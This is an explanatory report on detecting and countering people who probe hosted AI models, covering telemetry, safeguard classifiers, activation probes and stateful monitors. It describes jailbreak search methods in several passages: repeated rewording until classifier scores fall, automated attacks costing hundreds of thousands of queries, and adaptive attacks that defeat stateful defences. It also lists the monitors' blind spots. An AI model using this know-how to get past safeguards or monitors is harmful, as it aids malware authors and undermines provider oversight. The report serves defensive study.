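# Active defence against AI attacks: detecting and countering attackers who probe deployed systems

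## What active defence of an AI system means

Active defence of an AI system means detecting, studying and countering an attacker who is still preparing or carrying out an attack, using only systems that the defender controls. These attackers want a model's help with something its provider prohibits, such as writing malware or running a fraud. Most of the leading models run on their providers' own servers, and customers reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can therefore watch an attack on a hosted model, request by request, as it happens on the provider's machines.

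### Protection and probing

Developers first train a model to decline plainly harmful requests, and it refuses many of them on its own. They also add safeguard classifiers, separate models or detectors that score a user's input or the model's reply before it is sent, and can block it if the score is too high. Under its account rules, a provider can also ask for a payment card or proof of identity, limit the number of requests, suspend customers who break the terms of use, and keep its more sensitive services for people it has vetted. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a research outline from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a further category, maintenance safeguards, for fixing weaknesses quickly once somebody has found them, and much of active defence supports that work.

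An outside attacker can see hardly any of a system's safeguards. He does not know which phrasings the training covered, what the classifiers react to or where their thresholds lie, and the obvious way to find out is to send inputs and study the responses. This is called adversarial reconnaissance, which means probing a system to learn what it is, what it blocks and where its safeguards fail. The attacker hopes to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should prevent. An attacker who starts from a published jailbreak may need less probing, but he still has to check that it currently works on the target model. A typical search produces many failures before a success, and each failure passes through the provider's servers.

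### From air defence to computer security

The term "active defence" comes from the military. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms (DOD, 2021) defines it as "limited offensive action and counterattacks" that deny an enemy "a contested area or position". The contested area is usually clear on a battlefield, but in a computer network it could be the defender's own machines or the attacker's. A good deal of later confusion about the term seems to come from not specifying which.

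Denning and Strawser give a definition better suited to computers in *Active Cyber Defense*. They took the US military's definitions for air defence and replaced "air and missile" with "cyber". Active defence is then "direct defensive action taken to destroy, nullify, or reduce the effectiveness of" a threat, as when a Patriot battery shoots down a missile. Passive defence is every other measure that makes threats less effective, such as stealth paint. Encryption is also passive, since it makes stolen data useless to a thief but does nothing to stop the theft.

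A login page shows the difference between passive and active defence. A page that only rejects wrong passwords is passive, because an intruder can keep guessing and may eventually get in. If the page locks the account after three wrong guesses, it has an active element, because the intruder can no longer use that account, at least for a while. The lock does not stop him from trying a different account, and it does not help against someone who has stolen the right password. AI providers have the first problem too, because a suspended user can try to come back under another name.

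Denning and Strawser place an intrusion detection system nearer the passive end because it only raises an alarm. It becomes part of an active defence when something acts on the alarm, for instance by changing the firewall's rules to block the hostile traffic. A safeguard classifier is harder to place. It blocks particular harmful requests much as antivirus software, which Denning and Strawser count as active, blocks particular malicious files. But if the classifier's threshold is fixed, the sender can try again at once, as with a login page that rejects wrong passwords. A workable test for AI systems is whether the defence changes in response to the attacker. By that test, a classifier that refuses a request and changes nothing else is a fixed barrier, however good it is.

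Lachow, in *Active Cyber Defense* (a different work with the same title), observed that the term had no commonly accepted definition, and the definitions quoted in IT Law Wiki's *Active cyber defence* do differ. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines it as involving a pre-emptive operation or counter-operation against the source of an attack. The UK's cyber security strategy for 2016 to 2021 used the term to mean strengthening a network against attack. CNSSI 4009, a US government glossary, defines it as a "real-time capability to discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities". Depending on the definition, the term could cover hacking an attacker, patching servers or monitoring logs closely.

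One option is to give up on a sharp division. In *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security*, a webcast from the security training organisation SANS, Robert M. Lee explains a model with five categories: Architecture, Passive Defense, Active Defense, Intelligence and Offense. Active defence is in the middle, next to passive defence and two places away from offence. New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) presents the five as a continuum because not every action is easy to classify. A continuum is sensible for planning a security budget, but it is less help to a company that needs to know what it may lawfully do, because legality changes abruptly at one point on the scale.

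### Where hacking back begins

Hacking back means entering or damaging the attacker's own systems. Some writers treat it as the same thing as active defence, among them the law firm behind Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). The Australian government's glossary entry, *Active defence*, has an explicit warning against using the two terms interchangeably. (The entry has a difficulty of its own: it describes active defence as strengthening a network, and then distinguishes it from network hardening.)

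Denning and Strawser classify defences by where they have their effects and who has agreed to them. A defence is internal if its effects stay on the defender's own network and external if they reach other networks. An external defence is cooperative if the owner of the other network knows and consents, as when companies share lists of hostile addresses. Otherwise it is non-cooperative, as in hacking back.

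In one case, the government of Georgia moved from internal defence to a counterstrike. In 2011 its officials found that an intruder had put document-stealing malware on 300 to 400 computers in key agencies. They first took internal measures, cutting the connections to the server that was collecting the documents and cleaning the machines. When the intruder kept attacking, they deliberately let him infect one computer and left an archive on it, labelled as a Georgian agreement with NATO, with their own spyware hidden inside. He downloaded it, and the spyware turned on his webcam and searched his files. The defence became a counterstrike when the spyware ran on his computer, even though the bait had been on a Georgian one. Denning and Strawser allow that he was complicit in his own infection, since he had broken in and stolen the file.

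Georgia seems to have hacked the right person. The usual objection to hacking back is that defenders often hit the wrong target, because most attackers work through machines they have taken over, and the apparent source of an attack may be another victim. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* adds the risk of escalation, in which each side believes it is only defending itself.

US law limits active defence according to authorisation. The central statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, codified as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (govinfo), concerns people who access a computer "without authorization or exceeding authorized access". It has no general exception for victims, and according to Aspen Digital the prevailing view is that private parties may not hack back at all. The *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* similarly defines a "defensive measure" as one that detects,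 prevents or mitigates a threat, but excludes any measure that destroys a system, substantially harms it or gives unauthorised access to it. In the codified text at congress.wiki, this exclusion applies to systems that the defender does not own.

The same statute's definition of a "cybersecurity threat" excludes any action that solely breaks a consumer term of service. This exclusion matters more for AI than for ordinary network security, because someone who coaxes a chatbot into a forbidden answer may well have done nothing else. To act against that person, a provider would then have to rely more on its contract with them and its control of its own servers than on cybersecurity law.

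In August 2026 the US government made a narrow exception to the prohibition. The White House's presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted companies to break into or disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups, but only on the government's behalf and under its supervision, with written approval for every operation. Companies outside the programme gain no right to strike back, but they may pass on threat information that they collect in the normal course of business, which could in principle include an AI provider's. Participants also take on some legal risk. Cooley doubts whether the statute's exemption for law enforcement would fully shield a private firm from a civil suit, and points out that an American contract gives no immunity from other countries' hacking laws. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered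 offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the administration had not decided how to pay or protect participating firms.

An AI provider can do a great deal to defend its system without doing any of this. Because the attacker is using the provider's system, refusing his requests, slowing them down, studying them and closing his account are all internal measures in Denning and Strawser's sense. A honeypot, a decoy system that a defender sets up for attackers to attack, is also internal as long as nothing in it accesses the attacker's computer.

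### The loop

Active defence of a hosted model runs as a loop of five steps: record, detect, link, respond, update.

Recording comes first because the other steps depend on it. Telemetry is the set of records that a running service keeps about requests, responses, scores, accounts and connections. Monitors handle detection. A stateless monitor, such as the classifier with a fixed threshold, evaluates each request or conversation alone. A stateful monitor also takes into account earlier requests, possibly from other accounts, so it can detect that a harmless-looking question is the fortieth on the same subject in an hour. Linkage is evidence that several requests or accounts belong to the same actor. The provider uses this evidence to respond, perhaps by restricting an account or watching it more closely. It then updates its safeguards based on what it learned from the attack, and the cycle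 repeats with somewhat better protection.

Suppose an attacker, Daniel, wants a hosted model to write ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. On Monday he opens an account and sends sixty requests. The model refuses some, a classifier blocks others, and nineteen go through, most of them innocuous. The telemetry records the time, score and outcome of all sixty. The stateless monitor has already assessed each request separately and does nothing further. The stateful monitor assesses the requests together, finds forty-one refusals and blocks on one subject, and flags the account for review.

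On Tuesday a new account continues almost exactly where the first left off, using the same payment card. An analyst concludes that both accounts probably belong to one person, and the provider suspends both. Its engineers then review the nineteen requests that got past the safeguards. One came closer to ransomware than it should have, and the classifier had scored it far too low. They retrain the classifier on that request and variants of it. Before releasing the new version, they check that it still allows ordinary questions from people who defend against ransomware for a living. On Thursday someone with no connection to Daniel tries something similar, and the classifier blocks the first attempt.

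With only fixed barriers in place, Daniel could have kept trying until something worked. But his case makes detection look easier than it is, because harmless users can behave in similar ways. A student of computer security might also send sixty questions about ransomware in an evening, and two members of a household might share a card. A monitor should therefore be judged by how it treats harmless users as well as attackers. Its recall is the share of real attacks that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, conversations or accounts that it wrongly flags. If a service has 200 attacking accounts and 100,000 harmless ones, and a monitor flags 150 attacking accounts and 100 harmless ones, its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. Its precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Any monitor can reach perfect recall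 by flagging everybody, so recall is of little use without the false-positive rate.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Every step in Daniel's story depended on the provider seeing failed attempts. Someone attacking a hosted model has to test his attacks where the provider can see them, whereas in many other kinds of crime the preparation is hidden and the victim learns of it from the result. Each attempt adds to the evidence against the attacker and gives the provider more material for the next update.

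The provider has this advantage only if it keeps records, and under zero data retention contracts it does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. Some people can also misuse a model without using the ordinary user interface. The forms of access that AISI says a host has to defend also include insiders and fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers train a model further on their own data.

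The developer loses this advantage when a model can be downloaded. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately. If Daniel had used such a model, his sixty requests would have stayed on his own computer. The developer would have had no telemetry, no account to suspend and no way to force him to use a repaired version. AISI judges that once weights are public, system-level safeguards such as real-time monitors, along with access and maintenance safeguards, are "largely infeasible". Developers can still train the model to refuse, but users can fine-tune the refusals away or inspect the whole model to design attacks. A company that rents out access to a downloadable model can run the five-step loop on its own service, and some careless attackers will use that service. Others can run the weights elsewhere.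 Active defence hinders those attackers only if a hosted model can do something for them that no downloadable model can.

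## The traces that probing leaves and the records that capture them

Reconnaissance shows up in a provider's telemetry only when the attacker contacts the target system directly. Reading the company's research papers and engineering blog, or practising on a downloaded model that resembles the target, leaves the provider nothing to record. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems, lists these alongside Active Scanning, in which the attacker probes the target itself.

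The catalogue groups techniques by purpose. Reconnaissance means gathering information to plan a later operation, and Discovery means finding out what a system contains after gaining access to it. On a public chatbot the two overlap, because anyone who can open an account already has access.

### What the defender sees

Many organisations run a model on their own server with software such as Ollama, which does not require a password by default, and some leave the server open to the internet by mistake. Scanners look for these servers by sending a greeting or the word "ping" and waiting for a reply, then request a list of the available models. Zenity Labs ran decoy servers from February to June 2026 and received roughly 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses. A single greeting is not evidence of scanning, but one source sent "Hi" exactly 2,619 times to each of eight models.

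Security researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, scan in much the same way as attackers. Zenity Labs inferred a malicious campaign partly from the volume of scanning and partly from other security firms' warnings about nine of the ten busiest addresses. The warnings seem to be better evidence, since a research survey of the whole internet would also involve a lot of scanning.

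These scans also matter to the big providers, because an open server may be a relay that passes requests to a commercial model under its owner's account. Zenity describes a campaign that looked for such relays with deliberately innocuous questions and generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. When an attacker sends requests through a relay, the provider sees them as coming from a paying customer.

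An attacker who finds a model usually wants to know which one it is, because knowing the model family helps them choose suitable attacks. MITRE lists this technique as Discover AI Model Family. Another technique, Discover LLM System Information, covers attempts to learn how a developer has set the model up, including its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. Many ordinary users ask a chatbot which model it is, so a popular service needs to do little more than log the question, but a company should set an alert for it on a forgotten test server that should have no visitors.

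Attackers also test what gets blocked. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) showed that an outsider can usually tell whether a classifier blocked a request or the model refused it, and can learn which subjects the classifier covers. The defender is likely to see a burst of blocked requests.

Commercial monitoring tools already treat such clusters as reconnaissance. Datadog's *Data exfiltration attempts*, a detection rule for companies that run AI services, raises an alert when a service repeatedly blocks attempts to extract sensitive data. The alert's severity is low, or medium if the attempts also used instructions planted in a document or a tool's output. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* has a very low threshold and lists anyone with more than one violation.

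Rules like these are bound to flag innocent people, including the company's own staff. Elastic's *Unusual High Denied Sensitive Information Policy Blocks Detected* (2024) lists new model deployments and tests of updated policies as examples of false positives. Datadog's *AWS Bedrock Enumeration via ValidationException* treats a burst of failed calls as a sign that someone is working out which models are available, but a badly configured program may produce the same error.

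A long run of similar requests that mostly end in refusals leaves a much larger trace. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found jailbreaks against two of the strongest deployed defences. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. At a twentieth of a cent per query or less, price is unlikely to deter attackers, so the provider's best chance of noticing them is the number of queries they send.

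UK AISI ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The experiment therefore shows that these classifiers fail against a persistent attacker whom nobody stops. How far an ordinary customer would have got depends on how quickly the provider reacts to repeated refusals.

UK AISI concluded that improving the classifiers may not be enough, and that defenders should monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this attack.

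Human attackers are slower but still conspicuous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers of a newer version of Anthropic's system made about 198,000 attempts in roughly 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. The one serious weakness they found took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at that average rate.

Probing does not always trigger refusals that defenders can count. To learn whether particular data was in a model's training set, some attackers send hundreds or thousands of similar, individually harmless questions. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) looks for this activity by counting calls from one user to one model. Elastic warns that a fixed threshold catches only the most obvious cases.

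### The layers of telemetry

An alert about one request rarely shows whether the user is an attacker. Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that a prompt that trips a filter could be a researcher's curiosity, a typo or the first probe of a jailbreak. Lee finds better evidence in patterns across a whole session: how refusals accumulate, when the user is active and how evenly spaced the requests are. Lee used simulated users because no public set of labelled attack records exists, so this finding rests more on reasoning than on measurement. But the reasoning is sensible, and it implies that a provider needs several layers of records.

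The text of requests and responses is the most informative record. It shows what the user wanted, what reason they gave, and whether the model helped. It is also the most burdensome to store and check, because it contains private conversations and takes computing power to read. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

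Text can also mislead, because defenders often write about attacks too. When the Google team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for hacking help, the model wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.3% of short prompts on other subjects.

Classifier scores and refusals take only a few numbers per request to record, and they are useful mainly because they preserve near misses. If a classifier blocks at 0.80, a request that scores 0.78 goes through just as one that scores 0.01 does, but an analyst would want to know about it. The log should also record whether the classifier or the model refused a request, since an attacker whose requests were blocked by the classifier and are now refused by the model has got past the classifier. The scores should be kept in the log and not shown to users. MITRE lists discovering such outputs as an attack technique because they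 can expose a system's weaknesses.

A count of refusals can include the same mistake several times. Someone whose harmless request is wrongly blocked will often rephrase it and try again, so one false alarm can turn into five.

Only whoever runs a model has access to the signals inside it. As the model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports consistent patterns in the activations of several model families when they processed jailbreak prompts.

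*RouteScan* (2026) uses a different internal signal. Some models contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. RouteScan measures from the hardware which experts a prompt activates, without reading the text. Given one harmful and one harmless interaction, it ranked the harmful one higher more than 91% of the time. The researchers tried and failed to reconstruct prompts from these records, so a provider that cannot keep text might be able to keep these records instead. Internal signals take little computation to use, but a detector trained on one model's activations must be retrained when the model changes. It can also mistake a malware analyst for a malware author, much as a text monitor does.

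When a model works as an agent, running commands and opening files by itself, a log of its tool calls shows what it did as well as what it was asked to do. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) classifies writing patches as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful, while scanning a network depends on the purpose. A tester hired by the network's owner makes the same calls as an intruder, and the log does not include the tester's contract. Tool records are also bulky and can contain the customer's own files and passwords.

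Records of request timing and volume take up almost no storage and contain no conversation text. According to Lee, programs send requests at even intervals, while people send them irregularly and keep daily hours. But most programs that call a model are legitimate. A shop that has 50,000 product descriptions translated overnight sends similar requests at a steady rate until morning. Its traffic looks like an automated attack, except that the model refuses almost none of the requests.

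Account, payment and network data show when the apparent sender of the requests opened the account, which card they used and which address they connected from. The way a program opens an encrypted connection can also identify the software library it uses, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains, so a provider may be able to tell a script from a web browser. But a whole university may share one network address, and thousands of developers use the same popular library.

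These records can also describe the wrong person. When attackers take over existing credentials, a technique MITRE calls Valid Accounts, the name and card belong to the victim. AI Service Proxies, businesses that resell access to models, spread their customers' traffic over many accounts. Asking for more proof of identity helps somewhat, but it turns away legitimate customers who do not want to give it.

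### Scoring a request as it arrives

Most of these layers become useful only after some time has passed, but the classifier has to return its score while the user waits. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

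Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier could mistake a harmful reply for a harmless one if it read the reply without the request. They switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model produces it, together with the conversation so far. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per query, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

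The classifiers were arranged in a cascade to reduce computation. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal, so the first stage can flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

In the production version the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations. At each token it computes

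p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the constant, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer the user, so the extra work is tiny. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, against some 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

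Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over neighbouring tokens, because a probe that reacted to each token separately would be erratic and could block a reply over one odd word. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Their training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe is not penalised for scoring the harmless opening as harmless.

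When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The flagged traffic may include real attacks, so 0.05% is not exactly the false-positive rate. But since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher.

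| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in this table are more certain than the gains in security. The weakness rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries respectively. At the earliest system's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in the final system. They found one, which is encouraging but could be partly luck.

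Google's probes for Gemini have a narrower purpose, which is to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the user's input alone. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because averaging diluted the signal from a few harmful sentences. The probe they selected computes a score for each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

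| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | |
| Short, unrelated to security | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Long-running conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| In very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Developed over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
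| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the text monitor. Using the probe first, then sending the about 8% of prompts with inconclusive scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has deployed probes based on this work.

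The probe did worst on disguised attacks and on attacks that developed over several turns, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop an attacker who adapts. But those figures understate the probe's value as a source of telemetry. If each disguised attempt had an independent 42.5% chance of going undetected, the chance of ten attempts all going undetected would be only about 1 in 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once will probably work again, but a classifier too weak to keep a determined attacker out may still flag him many times before he succeeds.

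The probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI scores every token as a conversation proceeds, including those in an agent's tool calls, and keeps a running summary of what came before. They trained it on conversations in which each request, action and explanation had its own label, so its score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. Logging these changes is useful because failed and successful attempts call for different responses. The probe carries nothing over from one conversation to another, so it is still a stateless monitor.

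With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Running it took one extra processor and reduced the service's output speed by 0.6%. When the team replayed earlier attacks on their model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though attackers in a replay cannot adjust to the new defence. The 5% setting is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because Reflection AI deliberately chose difficult harmless sessions and Anthropic measured everyday traffic.

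### From test prompts to real users

To set a false-positive rate of 5%, an engineer scores a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. This works if real users write similar prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on tidy, curated instructions and then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which should have flagged 5%, flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it was protecting.

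Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false alarms, but at the stricter threshold some detectors missed most attacks of certain kinds, even when they were very good overall at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. A ranking figure like RouteScan's 91% is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks a monitor would catch at a false-positive rate that a large service could tolerate.

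Tehabsim and colleagues used four small, older models, and the size of the errors may well differ on current ones. But the mechanism applies to any classifier with a threshold, and a provider can guard against it by measuring errors on its own traffic, as Anthropic did.

### Ten lines from one account

Daniel, the would-be ransomware author, sent sixty requests on his first evening. The table shows how the first ten might look in a provider's log, with invented values. The classifier blocks any request that scores 0.80 or more. The fourth column gives the share of each request's wording that also appears in an earlier request.

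| Line | Time | Request, in summary | Shared wording | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:14:05 | Which model is this, and what tools does it have? | – | 0.02 | Answered |
| 2 | 20:14:32 | Asks for ransomware | 0% | 0.97 | Blocked |
| 3 | 20:14:58 | Same request, reworded | 81% | 0.95 | Blocked |
| 4 | 20:15:25 | Same request, reworded | 88% | 0.96 | Blocked |
| 5 | 20:15:51 | General question about encryption | 12% | 0.08 | Answered |
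| 6 | 20:16:18 | Same request as line 2, reworded | 90% | 0.89 | Blocked |
| 7 | 20:16:44 | Same request, reworded | 93% | 0.84 | Blocked |
| 8 | 20:17:11 | Same request, reworded | 94% | 0.71 | Model refused |
| 9 | 20:17:37 | Same request, reworded | 95% | 0.66 | Model refused |
| 10 | 20:18:04 | Same request, reworded | 94% | 0.38 | Partly answered |

Suppose that Priya, who looks after the computers at a small clinic, also has seven failures in ten requests that evening. Ransomware has locked the clinic's files, and she keeps pasting parts of the ransom note and some suspicious code into the chat to ask what they mean. Elastic's rule lists accounts with more than one violation, so it would list both accounts. The subject of the requests does not distinguish them, and neither does the highest score, because the code Priya pasted scored 0.98.

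The shared wording is more informative. Daniel repeatedly sends nearly the same text with small changes. Priya's requests differ because she adds information each time, such as the file name, the on-screen message or what she has already tried. One is just a complaint that the model is useless.

The falling scores are the most suspicious thing in Daniel's log. They drop from 0.96 at line 4 to 0.38 at line 10, although the request stays the same. Either the classifier is erratic or somebody is learning what it reacts to. Priya's scores, by contrast, rise and fall with what she pastes. As Daniel's scores fall, the outcomes change from blocks to refusals by the model and then to a partial answer, so line 10, despite its low score, is the one the engineers most need to see.

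His timing adds a little evidence. His requests are all 26 or 27 seconds apart, which suggests a script, whereas the gaps between Priya's range from 20 seconds to six minutes. But a developer testing a new product would also use a script. The question in line 1 is even weaker evidence, and so is the age of the account, since most people who open an account on a given evening have no interest in ransomware.

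If the provider deletes the text straight away, it loses the summaries. It also loses the shared wording, unless it has already compared the requests. It would still have the falling scores, but nobody could tell whether they belonged to one persistent request or several unrelated ones.

An analyst reviewing both accounts would look beyond the ten lines. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* suggests examining the last 24 hours of prompts and responses, checking for other alerts in the past 48 hours, and considering whether a human user would normally be active at that time of day. Priya's prompts alone should be enough to decide her case in a minute or two. Daniel's prompts look suspicious, but he could be a security researcher testing the safeguards without telling anyone.

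The provider may never find out whether a user was an attacker, which also makes it hard to judge how well the monitor works. In Lee's simulation, where every user's true identity was known, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The same detector scored 0.313 when measured against the incomplete and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have had.

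## Detecting an attack spread over many requests

The request on the tenth line of Daniel's log scored only 0.38, too low for a stateless monitor to block it. A stateful monitor could block it because it also tracks earlier requests, and Daniel had already sent the same one seven times. Researchers developed stateful monitoring for image classifiers several years before they applied it to language models.

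### Origins in image classification

An image classifier is a model that labels pictures, for instance as a dog or a truck. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that make the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier has to find these changes by trial and error, submitting many versions of the picture, each slightly different from the last.

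*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a monitor designed to detect this search. Earlier defences mostly checked inputs one at a time for adversarial examples, without much success. The monitor keeps a history of each account's recent pictures, stored as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (256 here) that represents an input, with similar inputs lying close together. For each new picture, the monitor finds the 50 closest pictures in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor reports an attack and the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of pictures sent in random order.

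They then ran two standard attacks against a classifier with this protection. Both still found an adversarial example every time, but one triggered 288 detections in about 14,700 queries and the other triggered 6,377 in about 325,000. Both rates work out to about one detection for every 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 earlier pictures to calculate its average and can start a fresh history after each detection, so it seems to have caught the attacks almost as soon as it could.

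The attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues measured the defence's strength by the number of accounts an attack would use up. Even the quicker attack would use up nearly 300 to get one picture mislabelled. Getting that many would be a serious obstacle if each account required a working payment card, but only a nuisance if a free email address were enough.

But a new account has an empty history, so each one gives the attacker another 50 queries before the monitor can react. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by comparing every picture with recent pictures from all users. The system turns many small samples of a picture into short codes and uses a set of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. Two nearly identical pictures share most of their codes. Looking up a code takes about the same time however many fingerprints are stored, so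 it is practical to search everybody's pictures at once.

Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. It rejects every matching picture, whichever account sent it, and as a result none of the attackers who continued after the first detection succeeded.

Both systems assume that harmless users rarely send near-identical pictures. They also worked best against attackers who did not expect them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) showed that attackers who adapted their methods could defeat four such defences, including these two. Researchers are still working on stronger versions, such as the one in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

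### The formal difference

Let xₜ stand for request number t, and let a monitor return 1 to reject a request and 0 to allow it. In the notation of Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, slightly simplified, a stateless monitor computes

C(xₜ)

from the present request alone. A stateful monitor also uses a state S, which is a record of what came before. It computes

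C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

and then updates the record:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here U is an update rule that the defender chooses, and the state starts out empty.

A login page that locks an account after three wrong guesses stores one number per account as its state, and its update rule adds one for each wrong password. Chen and colleagues' detector stores a list of embeddings for each account, while Blacklight stores one table of fingerprints for the whole service.

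The state a monitor keeps between requests determines which attacks it can detect. A count of refusals per account would have flagged Daniel on Monday evening, but the count for his new account would have started from zero on Tuesday. State that covers all traffic avoids this problem, but it is much larger, and the monitor has to check it for every request while the user waits.

A stateful monitor's mistakes are also harder to explain. When a stateless classifier wrongly blocks a question, an engineer can usually reproduce the error by sending the question again. A stateful monitor's decision may depend on what other users sent an hour earlier, so the engineer would also need a copy of the monitor's state from that moment.

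### Why text is harder

An altered picture must still look like the original, but a prompt can express the same request in entirely different words, so a monitor for text has to compare meanings. Ordinary users also send similar text all the time, as when thousands of people ask for help with a cover letter or paste in the same error message. A group of similar prompts is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a group of near-identical pictures, and usually just shows that a topic is popular. As Sabolić and colleagues point out, a monitor for text has to find the group and then also judge whether it is harmful.

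A theoretical result about images helps to show how these two difficulties combine. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, considered a monitor that treats two inputs as related if their embeddings are closer together than a threshold τ. A harmless pair within that distance causes a false alarm. Their proof implies a limit on the threshold:

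τ ≤ K · M / (1 − F)

F is the false-positive rate, M is the average distance between two ordinary inputs, and K is the largest factor by which the embedding can stretch a distance. If ordinary inputs lie close together (small M), the defender must choose a small τ to keep false alarms rare, so the monitor can detect only attacks whose inputs are very close to each other. In tests on up to a million pictures, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms.

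Detection is harder for text than for images because ordinary prompts cluster around popular topics and an attacker's prompts can differ more from one another than an attacker's images can. Hooda and colleagues proved their result for images with random noise added, so it does not give an exact limit for text, but it suggests that a defender cannot solve the problem just by adjusting the threshold.

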